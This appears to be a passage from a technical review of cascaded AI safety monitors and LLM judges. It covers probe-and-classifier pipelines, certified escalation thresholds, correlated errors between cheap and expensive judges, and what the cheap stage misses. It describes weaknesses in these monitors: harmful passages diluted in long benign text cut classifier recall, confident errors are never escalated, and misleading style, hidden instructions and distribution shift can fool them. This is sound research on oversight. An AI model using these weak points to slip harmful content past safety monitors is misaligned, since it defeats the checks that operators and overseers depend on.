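Specialized safety classifiers have the same weakness. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) hid short harmful passages in harmless Wikipedia text and tested 15 classifier configurations. As the total length grew from 256 to 32,768 words, average recall fell by about 50 percentage points. The drop varied widely, with recall falling from 84% to 69% for GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B and from 66% to 15% for Llama Guard 3.

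Chen and colleagues also tested whether recall fell because the text was longer or because the harmful passage made up less of it. Recall fell from 76% to 25% when they filled the text with harmless Wikipedia articles, but only from 85% to 68% when they filled it with copies of the harmful passage. Most of the loss therefore came from the passage's shrinking share of the text. Inside six of the models, the share of attention on that passage fell by a factor of three to five, much as it does in the attention probe.

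Splitting the text into chunks and judging each one separately improved the average performance of six classifiers by 22% across five benchmarks. This applies the rolling-window idea to text, with the same risk that each extra chunk adds another chance of a false alarm.

Training on long inputs reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Alfano and colleagues found that detection got worse for both their probe and the language models as more text preceded a chunk. The decline may not be due to length alone, because the content also changed with length and only 29 conversations had more than 128,000 preceding tokens. On 3,217 harmless coding sessions, some as long as a million tokens, their probe flagged 0.56%, compared with 1.62% for an attention probe. Kimi K3 flagged only 0.03%, although it judged whole sessions and used a separately chosen threshold. Rechecking the probe's flags with a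 language model could remove many of the false alarms on such sessions, provided the model doesn't also clear real attacks.

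## Judge cascades with a guaranteed rate of agreement

Kramár and colleagues set the thresholds for their Gemini cascade by minimizing an error score, which guarantees nothing about the error on new prompts. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, built a cascade that does have a guarantee. Its judges are language models that read text. The user picks a target rate of agreement with people in advance, such as 85%. With a stated probability, the cascade agrees with people at least that often on the items where it gives a verdict. It gives no verdict on the rest.

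### From abstaining to escalating

In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), Chow worked out when a classifier should decline to answer. If a wrong answer costs $20 and passing the item to a person costs $2, the classifier should pass it on whenever its chance of being wrong is above 10%. Nobody knows the true chance, so designers usually use an estimate, as *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* describes.

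FrugalGPT, a 2023 system from Stanford University, applied cascades to commercial language models. It sent a question to one model after another until a small trained model scored an answer as good enough. It matched GPT-4 at up to 98% lower cost. Two systems from 2024 used routers instead. Hybrid LLM predicted from the question whether a small model's answer would be good enough, and made up to 40% fewer calls to the large model without losing quality. RouteLLM was trained on people's votes on pairs of chatbot answers and more than halved the cost in some tests.

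A cascade that escalates whenever the cheap judge is unsure applies Chow's rule, with the price of the expensive judge as the cost of declining. This is the best policy if the expensive judge is equally reliable on every item. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derived the best rule for the general case:

escalate *x* if P(expensive judge is right on *x*) − P(cheap judge is right on *x*) > *c*

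Here *c* is the gain in accuracy that would justify the price of the call. Pona and colleagues train a probe to predict delegation value, which is closely related to this difference.

Jitkrittum and colleagues showed that escalating on confidence alone does badly when the larger model is a specialist, the labels are noisy, or the data change between training and use. In one experiment, the smaller image classifier had trained on every class, while the larger one had trained on all the dog pictures but only 2% or 4% of the rest. Confidence alone sent the larger model many pictures from classes it had barely trained on. A small network that read the smaller classifier's output learned to send mostly dogs, which made the cascade more accurate for the same number of escalations. When the larger model had trained on everything, confidence alone worked about as well as the network. One version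 of the learned rule also overfitted its training data and failed on new pictures.

### Simulated annotators

Jung and colleagues give the judge a pair of answers and ask which one people would prefer. The probability that the judge assigns to its choice poorly predicts whether people will agree. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, GPT-4-turbo's probabilities were off by about 22 percentage points on average, mostly because they were too high.

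The researchers therefore prompt the same judge *N* times. Each prompt contains *K* examples of choices by a different human annotator, and the judge predicts what that annotator would choose here. The confidence is the highest average probability that any answer *y* receives:

c(x) = max over y of (1/N) Σⱼ p(y | x, examples from annotator j)

With five annotators, the probabilities for answer A might be 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.7. Their average is 0.72, so the judge picks A with a confidence of 0.72.

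This reduced the average gap from 21.7 points to 9.5 for GPT-4-turbo, and from 37.4 to 7.5 for Mistral-7B, a small open model. Most of the improvement for GPT-4-turbo probably comes from averaging over several prompts rather than from imitating particular people, because the gap still fell to 11.3 points when the researchers replaced the annotators' choices with random ones.

The confidence still only roughly separates verdicts that humans agree with from those they don't. Its AUROC for predicting human agreement on AlpacaEval was 0.72 for GPT-4-turbo and 0.63 for Mistral-7B. The guarantee holds even when the ranking is weak, but the cascade has to abstain more often.

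### Testing thresholds in a fixed order

Jung and colleagues use a calibration set, usually 500 items with human labels, to find a threshold. They start with a very high threshold and work down. At each one, they count the items on which the judge's confidence is at or above the threshold, and how many of its verdicts on those items disagree with the human labels. The threshold passes if the data rule out a true disagreement rate above the limit α.

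Suppose the target is 85% agreement, so the allowed disagreement rate, α, is 15%, and the allowed chance of a mistaken pass, δ, is 10%. A threshold passes if a true disagreement rate of 15% would produce as few disagreements as were observed, or fewer, at most 10% of the time.

| Threshold | Items at or above it | Disagreements | Chance of so few at a true rate of 15% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
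| 0.95 | 50 | 3 (6%) | 4.6% | Passes |
| 0.90 | 100 | 9 (9%) | 5.5% | Passes |
| 0.85 | 200 | 25 (12.5%) | 19% | Fails |
| 0.80 | 300 | 33 (11%) | 3% | Not tested |

The judge will give a verdict only when its confidence is 0.90 or more. At 0.85 the observed disagreement rate is below 15%, but a worse judge could easily have got the same result by chance. The procedure therefore stops at 0.85 and never tests 0.80, which would have passed.

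The method is valid because it tests thresholds in a fixed order and stops at the first failure. If an auditor tried many thresholds and kept whichever passed, each bad one would have a separate chance of passing by luck. With a fixed order, the procedure can end on a bad threshold only if the first bad one it tests passes, which has at most a 10% chance of happening. The first threshold on the list must be low enough to include at least 15 items, because with fewer, even perfect agreement cannot rule out a disagreement rate of 15%.

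The resulting guarantee is

P(verdict agrees with people | the judge gives a verdict) ≥ 1 − α, with probability at least 1 − δ

The 10% allows for an unrepresentative calibration sample. If 1,000 teams each labelled their own sample, about 900 or more would get a threshold that achieves at least 85% agreement.

For a cascade, the researchers calibrate the cheapest judge first, remove the items it settles, and calibrate the next judge on the rest. They also divide δ among the judges, so with three judges each test has to meet 3.3% instead of 10%, and both rows that pass in the example would fail.

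*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) identifies a gap in the proof for its own, similar step-by-step procedure. The earlier thresholds determine which items are left for a later one, and those earlier thresholds were set using the same labelled data. This gap seems to apply to Jung's cascade too, but the effect is probably small. In Salem's tests, changing one calibration item altered fewer than 0.5% of decisions on average. Using separate data for each step closes the gap, but on one benchmark it lowered coverage, the share of items that get a verdict, by between 0.6 and 5.5 percentage points.

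### Coverage, agreement and cost

Jung and colleagues used Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, in that order, on three collections of human preferences. TL;DR contains summaries of online posts, Chatbot Arena contains conversations between users and chatbots, and Auto-J is a benchmark for judges. The researchers repeated each experiment 1,000 times with different random splits of the data into calibration and test sets.

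| Dataset | Target | Coverage | Runs that met the target | Share of verdicts from GPT-4 | Share of items GPT-4 read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% | 43.5% | 69% |
| Chatbot Arena | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% | 17.5% | 48% |
| Auto-J | 80% | 42.6% | 90.2% | 28.9% | 70% |

The success rates match the guaranteed 90%. Simpler methods met the target far less often. Accepting GPT-4's verdicts whenever its unadjusted confidence was 0.85 or more met the Chatbot Arena target in 0.1% of runs. Choosing the loosest threshold with an observed disagreement rate below the limit, without a statistical test, met it in 54.4% of runs with GPT-4.

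The last column follows from the others and matters for the cost. GPT-4 gives few of the verdicts on Chatbot Arena, but it also reads the 36.8% of items on which the whole cascade abstains. These items cost the most because every judge reads them.

Simulated annotators raise the cost because each one is a separate call. With five, the Chatbot Arena cascade cost 2.85 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every item. With one, it cost 0.66 times as much, and coverage was only slightly lower, at 60.9%. An operator who wants to save money should therefore use a single annotator, at least on this dataset.

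A lower agreement target saves much more money. GPT-4 alone agreed with people on 77.8% of Chatbot Arena items. With an 80% target and one simulated annotator, the cascade covered 77.6% of items at about a fifth of GPT-4's cost. A version with Mixtral-8×7B in place of GPT-4 covered 68.3% at about an eighth of GPT-4's cost. Neither cost includes paying people to label the remaining items.

The cascade tends to abstain where people disagree. In a sample with three to five annotators per item, an average of 81.5% of annotators chose the majority answer on items where the cascade abstained, compared with 90.2% on the others. Some of the items where it abstained may have no clear right answer, which is the noisy-label problem that Jitkrittum and colleagues describe. An operator could save money by learning to abstain on such items earlier.

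### Newer judges

*Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (Jin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reran the method with newer open models, a target of 85% and a promised success rate of 90%. HH-RLHF, the fourth dataset, contains preferences about helpful and harmless answers. The table gives the share of runs that met the target.

| Dataset | Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-72B, GPT-OSS-120B | Mistral-7B, Llama3-70B, GPT-OSS-120B |
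|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 90.8% | 72.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 90.2% | 74.0% |
| TL;DR | 73.6% | 59.0% |
| HH-RLHF | 46.9% | 37.0% |

Jin and colleagues blame confidence scores that don't rise steadily with human agreement. They trained a small network to produce scores that follow agreement more consistently. Success rose in all eight settings, but on HH-RLHF it reached only 51.6% and 42.8%.

Their explanation is hard to accept in full. A badly ordered score should reduce coverage, not validity, as in the worked example, where the procedure stopped at 0.85 and never reached 0.80. The theorem should also have applied, because the calibration and test items were random splits of the same data. Yet one variant, which used the judge's plain probability as its confidence, gave verdicts on 58.6% of HH-RLHF items and missed the target in all 1,000 runs. Chance variation in the test items can't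 account for that. A difference in how the two groups ran the test, such as one group continuing past a failed threshold, would explain it better.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses a similar binomial bound for a judge that sends uncertain items to a second mode of evaluation. Its guarantee did hold in testing, as the share of accepted verdicts that were wrong stayed at or below the target in every configuration.

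### Choosing among many answers

Jung's method compares two answers at a time. With ten candidates, the judge's probability is spread over more answers, and its confidence predicts agreement less well. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having each judge shortlist candidates before choosing one. The paper calls this a two-stage method, and each judge in a cascade performs both stages.

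To set the length of the shortlist, the researchers record where the judge ranked people's favourite for each item in the calibration data. With 99 items and a goal of 90%, the length is the 90th smallest of these positions. If that is 3, the judge always keeps its top three. The judge then picks the highest-scoring of these if its score is far enough ahead of the runner-up's. Fixed-order testing sets the threshold for this lead. If the shortlist contains the favourite 90% of the time, and the choice from such shortlists is right 90% of the time, the overall agreement is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%.

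Li and colleagues tried five cascades of two or three open models on TL;DR with ten candidate summaries. All five met the 81% target in 91.4% to 94.2% of runs, compared with 63.5% to 68.3% without the shortlist. The shortlist also raised coverage from 57–63% to 74–81%. For comparison, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with people on 58% of items when it had to answer every time.

The 81% guarantee requires the extra assumption that the shortlist is at least as reliable on items with a clear winner as on items in general. This held in the researchers' data. The failures without a shortlist are as puzzling as those in Jin's rerun, and Gaojie Jin and Tianjin Huang worked on both studies, so an independent replication would be useful.

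The three-judge cascades also save less than Li and colleagues suggest. They write that these cascades call the strongest model on fewer than 30% of items, but that figure is the model's share of the verdicts. In the cascade of two Llama models and GPT-OSS-120B, the strongest model gave 29% of the verdicts, which covered 81% of items, and also read the 19% that got no verdict. It therefore read about 42% of all items.

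### A rare class inside a good average

The guarantee is an average over all accepted items. Suppose an auditor uses a certified judge to label messages as threatening or harmless, and a few of the threats are in code. The judge is confident about 500 calibration items:

| Kind of message | Verdicts | Verdicts that agree with people |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 490 | 441 (90%) |
| Coded threats | 10 | 0 (0%) |
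| All | 500 | 441 (88.2%) |

With 59 disagreements in 500, the threshold passes easily. If the true disagreement rate were 15%, we would see 59 or fewer only about 2% of the time, which is low enough even for a cascade of three judges. The guarantee of 85% agreement is correct, even though the judge is wrong about every coded threat. The judge is confident about these messages, so the cascade sends none of them to a stronger judge, which might make the same confident mistake anyway.

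Abstaining more often can make this worse. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on five image and text datasets in which a misleading cue usually goes with the right answer. For example, chest X-rays of patients with fluid around the lung often show a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to look for the tube. It then misses patients with fluid but no tube, who may still be untreated.

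In all five collections, average accuracy rose as the classifier abstained more, but accuracy on the worst group often did not improve as much. When the task was to recognize hair colour in photographs of faces, accuracy on the worst group fell because the classifier was most confident where the cue misled it. On a language task, abstaining on half the items raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst.

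An auditor can certify a separate threshold for each group. Salem and colleagues did this with school science questions grouped by difficulty, with an error limit of 10%. When the mix of groups changed moderately, the ordinary method with a single threshold exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials. When the mix did not change, two of their three models never exceeded the limit in 500 trials with separate thresholds, but did so in about 10% of trials with a single threshold. Separate thresholds also reduced coverage from 84.9% to 47.8% for one of these models and from 69.5% to 47.5% for the other.

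To set a threshold for each group, the auditor has to know the groups in advance and have labels for each. If five groups share a 5% chance of failure equally, each needs at least 44 accepted items with no errors to certify a 10% limit on its error rate. If a group makes up one item in a thousand, the auditor would need to label about 44,000 randomly sampled items to find that many.

### New items unlike the calibration data

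The guarantee also assumes that new items come from the same source as the calibration set. Suppose a judge disagrees with people on 10% of its accepted verdicts, and then a new kind of item appears on which it is just as confident but disagrees with them 40% of the time. Once the new kind makes up more than a sixth of accepted verdicts, overall disagreement exceeds the guaranteed limit of 15%.

Jung and colleagues also calibrated the cascade on answers from one set of chatbots and tested it on answers from others. This was a mild change, because the questions came from the same collection. The cascade still met every target in more than 90% of runs, although coverage at the 85% target was 55.4%, compared with 63.2% in the main experiment.

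Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) report a harder test in *False Floors*, a study of routers that choose which language model should answer a request, with the aim of reducing harmful answers. They measured how much worse a learned sorting rule performs when requests come from unfamiliar categories, though they did not test certified thresholds. Their main dataset has 393 requests in seven categories, with answers from 44 models. A predictor of harmful answers that used only the request had an AUROC of 0.86 when training and test requests came from the same categories, and 0.65 when the researchers held out whole categories for testing.

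They also found that the usual baseline becomes misleading under such a change. Some evaluations compare a router with the single model that did best on the test data, but an operator wouldn't have those results in advance. The next table gives the rate of harmful answers on held-out categories.

| Models to choose from | Best model, picked on test data | Best model, picked on training data | Router |
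|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7% | 23.0% | 22.3% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 16.2% | 13.9% |
| 44 | 0% | 11.3% | 8.2% |

The router compares poorly with the model picked with hindsight and fairly well with the one an operator could have picked. It rarely divided requests between models, so its advantage came almost entirely from settling on a better single model. With a pool of two models, it used both on only 0.5% of the sets of held-out requests, and with larger pools it never used more than one. On random splits, where the categories were familiar, it did use several models, and on average it beat even the model picked with hindsight.

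In this dataset, hindsight made a difference of 4.5 percentage points for pairs of models on held-out categories and 0.3 points on random splits, but much of that gap came from requests about copyrighted text. The researchers had set a criterion in advance for a larger effect on held-out categories than on random splits, and three of seven safety datasets met it.

A judge cascade may do better than these routers because it can use the score of a judge that has examined the item. But its certified threshold lacks this protection because it depends entirely on the old labels. Salem and colleagues report that recalibrating on suitable new data restored their guarantees after a change in the prompts. An operator has to notice the change first, though, and can't do so from the cascade's confidence scores if the judge is as confident on the new items as on the old.

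## When cheap and expensive judges make the same mistakes

A cascade with well-chosen thresholds can still perform poorly if the expensive judge gets the same items wrong as the cheap one. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, measured how often judges make the same mistakes. They gave 5,003 human-labeled items to two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, and to three inexpensive language models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

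### Two kinds of judge

Each item is a text plus one criterion, such as a learner's essay and the quality of its grammar. Two of the nine sets of items use yes-or-no questions about chemistry answers and chatbots' health advice. The other seven mostly use rating scales for essays, dialogues and written answers.

A language-model judge reasons about the criterion, then writes a verdict with an explanation, and the vendor charges for every token the judge writes. A decision model takes the text and a list of questions and returns a probability for each permitted answer. When rating grammar on a five-level scale, it might return 0.1, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, which the researchers would read as level 2.

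The two designs are more alike than this suggests. The Decider is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model. Jev's maker has not disclosed its training data. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) compared an open decision model with the language model it came from, limiting the language model to a one-token answer. Both took a little over a tenth of a second, so the decision model's speed comes from not writing text.

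Jev judged all 5,003 items in 29 seconds for 6 cents. Luna cost $1.84, DeepSeek $4.18 and Gemini $20.59, and the fastest of these three took 14 minutes. These prices are for judging one criterion at a time. Language models cost less when they judge all of a text's criteria together, as decision models do, but across both setups they still cost 16 to 357 times as much as a decision model.

Each decision model has 27 comparisons, one for each language model on each set. With one criterion at a time, Jev was significantly better in four and significantly worse in four, while the Decider was better in eight and worse in five. In the other setup, the Decider was significantly worse in six, the most for either model. Many of the remaining comparisons, including 11 of Jev's 27, were inconclusive, so they don't show that the two judges are equally good.

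On some sets, a judge can match a language model and still often be wrong. Jev gave the same level as the human label on 13.4% of essay items, Gemini on 29.8% and the Decider on 47.1%. On assistant replies, a fixed answer given regardless of the reply was right 60.0% of the time, more often than Jev or any of the three language models.

### Measuring shared errors

When several judges are each too strict, they will often give the same wrong answer, even if nothing about the particular item misled them. Rao and Callison-Burch allow for this in their baseline. When a decision model gives a wrong answer, they check whether a language model gives the same one. They then look up how often that language model gives that answer on other items with the same criterion and human label.

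Suppose the raters put the grammar of some essays at level 4 and Jev puts it at level 2, while Luna answers 2 for 60% of the other essays at level 4. If the two judges' errors were independent, Luna would repeat Jev's mistake 60% of the time. A much higher rate would mean that something about these essays misleads both judges.

The researchers took Jev's 12 most confident mistakes in each of the seven graded sets, 84 in all. The three language models gave 252 verdicts on them, and 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's answer. The expected share would be 50.3% if the models' mistakes were independent of Jev's. For the Decider's most confident mistakes, the share was 86.5%, against an expected 47.9%. With the vendors' more expensive models, the share was still 94.8% for Jev and 79.8% for the Decider.

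Across all of Jev's mistakes, the excess over the baseline was smaller, at 8.6 percentage points on essays and 18.8 to 34.2 points on the other graded sets. Repetition was most common where Jev was most confident, and a cascade doesn't escalate those items.

The measure can also miss shared failures. On essays, the language models did not repeat the Decider's confident mistakes more often than the baseline predicts, yet all 36 of their verdicts were wrong, so escalating these items would not have corrected any of them. In 20 cases, the models gave a level even further below the human label than the Decider did.

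### Wrong labels and unstated rules

If a human label is wrong, two judges that both give the right answer will appear to share an error. In the six graded sets with several raters per item, 62 of Jev's 72 confident mistakes were on items where the raters disagreed. Rater disagreement can't explain the repeated mistakes on the other ten.

To check some of the labels in *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026), one author reviewed 26 factual answers that both Jev and GPT-6 Astra, a much more expensive model, seemed to have judged wrongly. The reviewer did not see the labels or the models' verdicts. For 24 of the answers, the evidence did not support the label.

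Raters may also follow rules that the judges are not given. Jev and the three language models graded lower than the raters on six of the seven graded sets. 36% of essay items have labels in the top two levels, but none of these judges put more than 4.2% there. Raising all of Jev's essay grades by one level would increase its accuracy from 13.4% to 50.4%.

Another criterion is whether a chatbot "is able to recover from errors that it makes". Many raters answered "not applicable" when they saw no error, and the label is the average of only the remaining ratings. Jev answered "no" for eight dialogues and the Decider for seven, and all of these answers were wrong.

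General strictness can't explain the rise from 50.3% to 96.0%, because the baseline already includes it. A rule that affects only certain items could explain part of the rise. Rao and Callison-Burch call this explanation exploratory, since they did not rerun the judges with the raters' instructions or with example essays.

An experiment by Delaunay shows how an unclear question can mislead both cheap and expensive judges. Delaunay asked three decision models and two ordinary language models whether the patient in each of 300 invented emergency notes required immediate care. The models answered yes for most patients who were urgent but stable, whereas the labels counted only those who needed resuscitation. Stating that boundary in the question raised the accuracy of all five models by 15 to 25 percentage points. Auditors should therefore try rewriting a criterion before they pay for a second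 judge.

### The condition for a gain in accuracy

Suppose the expensive judge's verdict replaces the cheap judge's on every escalated item. On those items, the cascade gives the same answers as the expensive judge would alone. Any difference in accuracy must come from the items that the cheap stage keeps, and only from those where one judge is right and the other is wrong. With *N* items in total,

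accuracy of cascade − accuracy of expensive judge = (b − c) / N

Here *b* is the number of kept items that only the cheap judge gets right, and *c* is the number that only the expensive judge gets right. The cascade is more accurate than the expensive judge alone only if *b* is larger than *c*, that is, if the cheap judge is more accurate on the items it keeps.

Suppose the cheap judge keeps the 500 of 1,000 items it is most confident about. It is right on 95% of these and 65% of the rest. The expensive judge is right on 85% of all items.

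| | Independent errors | Same items hard for both |
|---|---|---|
| Expensive judge's accuracy on kept items | 85% | 95% |
| Expensive judge's accuracy on escalated items | 85% | 75% |
| Kept items only the cheap judge gets right (b) | 71 | 0 |
| Kept items only the expensive judge gets right (c) | 21 | 0 |
| Accuracy of the cascade | 90% | 85% |

In the last column, both judges are wrong about the same 25 kept items. The cascade is as accurate as the expensive judge alone, with half as many calls to it. Shared errors therefore make a cascade a safer way to save money if the goal is only to match the expensive judge.

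For a one-sided filter, *b* is the number of false alarms the cheap stage prevents, and *c* is the number of bad items it clears that the expensive judge would have caught. When bad items are rare, accuracy can rise despite a serious loss of recall. In the earlier example of a million items, *b* is about 950 and *c* is 9.5, so accuracy rises while recall falls.

### Cascades replayed

Rao and Callison-Burch used their recorded verdicts to work out what cascades from a decision model to a language model would have answered. They compared each cascade with the best single judge, whether a language model or the decision model. The next table gives the difference in percentage points, using the best threshold for each set. These results are optimistic because the researchers chose each threshold on the same items they used for scoring.

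| Set | Jev first | Decider first |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry answers | −0.4 | +0.7 |
| Health advice | +2.0 | 0.0 |
| Essays | 0.0 | −3.7 |
| Single dialogue turns | −5.2 | +0.2 |
| Whole dialogues | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Assistant replies | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| Long answers to questions | +0.6 | +1.7 |
| Replies in conversations about facts | +0.3 | −3.9 |
| Replies in conversations with a persona | +1.3 | +1.0 |

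The large negative numbers arise because a decision model can answer the same question in more than one format. On single dialogue turns, Jev was most accurate when it rated the text on a scale, but the cascade used Jev's choice among labelled options.

Other setups did not help much. With an inexpensive language model as the second judge, the largest gain was 2.7 points, which came when the language models reasoned for longer. With the vendors' more expensive models, no cascade beat the best single judge, whether cheaper or more expensive, by more than 1.7 points. When the researchers chose thresholds on half of the texts and tested them on the other half, Jev's cascades in the table's setup did worse than the best single judge on six of the nine sets.

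For Jev, the reason was that *b* was small. In the best cascade for each graded set, Jev alone was right on at most 14 of the kept items. The reason was different for the Decider, which was often already the best single judge. On essays, its cascade beat the language model it escalated to by 17.4 points but was little more accurate than the Decider by itself. Gemini was right on only 9.4% of the essay items that the Decider got wrong. The Decider also did well on assistant replies, but its training data included labels from that benchmark.

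A cascade with Jev first could match the best language model on seven of the nine sets for less than half the cost.

### A stronger second judge

Li and colleagues had AI judges pick the better of two answers, and escalated Jev's doubtful verdicts to GPT-6. With a threshold fixed in advance, the cascade was right on 93.4% of 1,610 pairs, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, at 41% of GPT-6's cost.

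On JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult questions, Jev was wrong on 75 of 350 pairs and GPT-6 on 24. Both were wrong on 15 pairs, compared with about five if their errors were independent (75 × 24/350). GPT-6 still corrected 60 of Jev's 75 mistakes, probably because many of the questions require working out a result in mathematics, logic or code, where step-by-step reasoning helps.

The cascade's gain over GPT-6 came from easier pairs, where each judge was right on some that the other missed. It did not beat GPT-6 on JudgeBench. GPT-5.6 Sol was more accurate than GPT-6 at half the price, and a cascade from Jev to Sol was right on 91.2% of 4,850 items, against 91.1% for Sol alone. The gain therefore nearly disappears when measured against the best single judge, as it did for Rao and Callison-Burch.

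### Judges with different inputs

Choosing language models from different companies doesn't ensure that they make different errors. Rao and Callison-Burch cite two studies from 2025. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Kim, Garg and colleagues, covered more than 350 models and found that the larger and more accurate ones had highly correlated errors, even across companies. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*, by Goel, Strüber and colleagues, found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

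The results for Anthropic's probe are more encouraging, since its scores correlated less with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. One possible reason is that a probe reads another model's activations, while a decision model reads the same text as the language model that checks it. If so, giving the two judges different inputs would help more than giving them different output formats.

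That comparison is tentative because Anthropic measured the correlation between scores on attacks, whereas Rao and Callison-Burch counted repeated wrong answers on graded texts. None of the work reviewed applies both measures to the same judges and items. The formula above also does not apply to Anthropic's system, because the probe's score still counts on escalated items.

### How far to trust the confidence score

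Even if the judges' errors are independent, a cascade needs a confidence score that tends to be lower when the cheap judge is wrong. On six of the seven graded sets, Jev's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.70. On the seventh, essays, the AUROC was 0.49, no better than chance, and matching Gemini cost 99.8% as much as using Gemini for everything. Li and colleagues found higher AUROCs for pairs of answers, 0.88 on ordinary questions and 0.73 on JudgeBench.

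They also tried other cheap judges in front of GPT-6. For each one, they used 96 labelled pairs to find the loosest threshold that kept the cascade within two points of GPT-6. The table gives the results on JudgeBench, where guessing would be right half the time. The second column gives accuracy on all 350 pairs, and the other columns cover the 270 held out for testing.

| Cheap judge | Accuracy alone | Share escalated | Cascade minus GPT-6 | Cost relative to GPT-6 |
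|---|---|---|---|---|
| PairRM | 54.3% | 100% | 0.0 points | 100% |
| Qwen3 32B | 66.9% | 96.3% | −0.4 | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 64.0% | 91.9% | −0.7 | 98% |
| Jev | 78.6% | 64.8% | −0.7 | 67% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 71.1% | 36.7% | −7.4 | 39% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.0% | 20.4% | −4.4 | 31% |

With the first three judges, the cascade escalated 92% to 100% of items and saved almost nothing. PairRM, an older ranking model, was close to chance, so the cascade could meet the target only by escalating everything. The last two judges saved the most, but they were too confident when they were wrong. Gemini 3 Flash alone was nearly as accurate as Jev, so a judge's accuracy doesn't reliably predict how well it will work as a cheap stage.

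Decision models also differ widely in calibration. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) reports an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 6.8 percentage points for Jev and 26.6 for Vega-27B. Vega was right 78% of the time, but its average confidence was only 0.51, so a threshold that suits Jev would send far too many of Vega's items to the expensive judge.

Calibration also depends on the type of question. Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, ran Jev on 37 datasets and found its probabilities well calibrated when it chose among options, but its yes-or-no answers needed a tuned threshold. On 116 prompts, some containing hidden instructions, Jev's scores had an AUROC of 0.982, but the usual threshold of 0.5 missed half of the attacks.

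These tests mostly check the probability of the chosen answer. *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (Porcedda, 2026) checked the probabilities of all the options. It assumed that Jev suppresses a third answer, "I don't know", and correcting for this raised the median agreement with the true probabilities from 0.771 to 0.978. An even split between two options may therefore mean that Jev lacks the information to answer. If so, a second judge reading the same text may not do better.

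The confidence score itself adds little. In the seven open decision models that Delaunay tested, the software calculates it from the highest probability *p* and the number of options *K*:

confidence = (K × p − 1) / (K − 1)

For probabilities of 0.896, 0.061 and 0.043, this formula gives 0.844. An earlier version of the software used a different formula, which gives 0.632. With an escalation threshold of 0.8, the software update would have changed whether this item was escalated, even though the model's answer was the same. Setting the threshold on the probability itself avoids this problem.

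Misleading style is harder to guard against. Li and colleagues tested Jev on pairs where one answer was more elaborately written than the other. Among the pairs Jev judged with a probability of at least 0.9, it was wrong on 1.5% when the better answer was the more elaborate one and 7.9% when the worse answer was. On those misleading pairs, a threshold of 0.99 would have brought the cascade up to GPT-6's accuracy, but 76% of them would have been escalated.

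## Which items the cheap stage loses and how the loss can be measured

Escalating enough items to catch nearly all of the cheap judge's confident mistakes can cost almost as much as running the expensive judge on everything, so cascades used in practice let some mistakes through. The table compares how much each of the eight cases saves and whether anyone checked the items that would not have reached the expensive stage.

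| What is judged | Cheap stage | Expensive stage | What gets escalated | Saving | Check of the other items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations of features | Detection by a cheap judge | Detection by a stronger judge | Lowest-scoring fifth (only a proposal) | About 80% of the cost | Partly: 200 random features, read by hand |
| Model components | Gradient estimate | Activation patching | Largest estimates | About 98% of the time per layer | Yes, exact tests of every component |
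| Tokens in a transcript | Classifier on chat structure | Written description, read by a judge | Top 5% of tokens | 95% of descriptions | Yes, all 4.7 million tokens |
| High-stakes conversations | Probe | Language model | Middle of the ranking, or largest predicted benefit | About 60% of calls | Yes, on labelled test sets |
| Exchanges with Claude | Probe | Text classifier | What the probe flags (5.5%) | About 94% of the classifier's compute | Only on labelled attacks and through red-teaming |
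| Prompts to Gemini | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Scores between two thresholds | About 92% of calls | Yes, on labelled test sets |
| Pairs of answers | Mistral-7B, then GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Confidence below a certified threshold | About 80% of the cost, at an 80% target | Yes, against human labels |
| Texts graded on one criterion | Jev or the Decider | Language model | Low confidence | Over half the cost on most sets | Yes, all 5,003 items |

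The thorough checks of what the first stage misses used collections small enough to judge in full. Kramár and colleagues ran the exact test on every component of their research models, and Rao and Callison-Burch gave every item to every judge. An operator who could fully judge all daily traffic would not need a cascade. The published tests of the Claude and Gemini probes use labelled attacks and give no miss rate for the live traffic that the probes clear.

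Even a complete check measures the loss only against the expensive stage. In the check by Torrielli and colleagues, a skipped token counts as a loss only if its description mentions the threat, so the measured loss is zero if no description mentions it.

### Causes of loss

The cheap judge confidently scores some bad items as harmless. Escalating more items helps, but it can greatly increase the expensive judge's workload. When Jev screened responses for harm, a stricter confidence limit removed most of the confident misses but more than tripled the share of responses escalated. A different cheap judge helps if it makes mistakes on different items. Random checks can find confident errors because they select items regardless of the cheap judge's score, but many checks are needed when such errors are rare.

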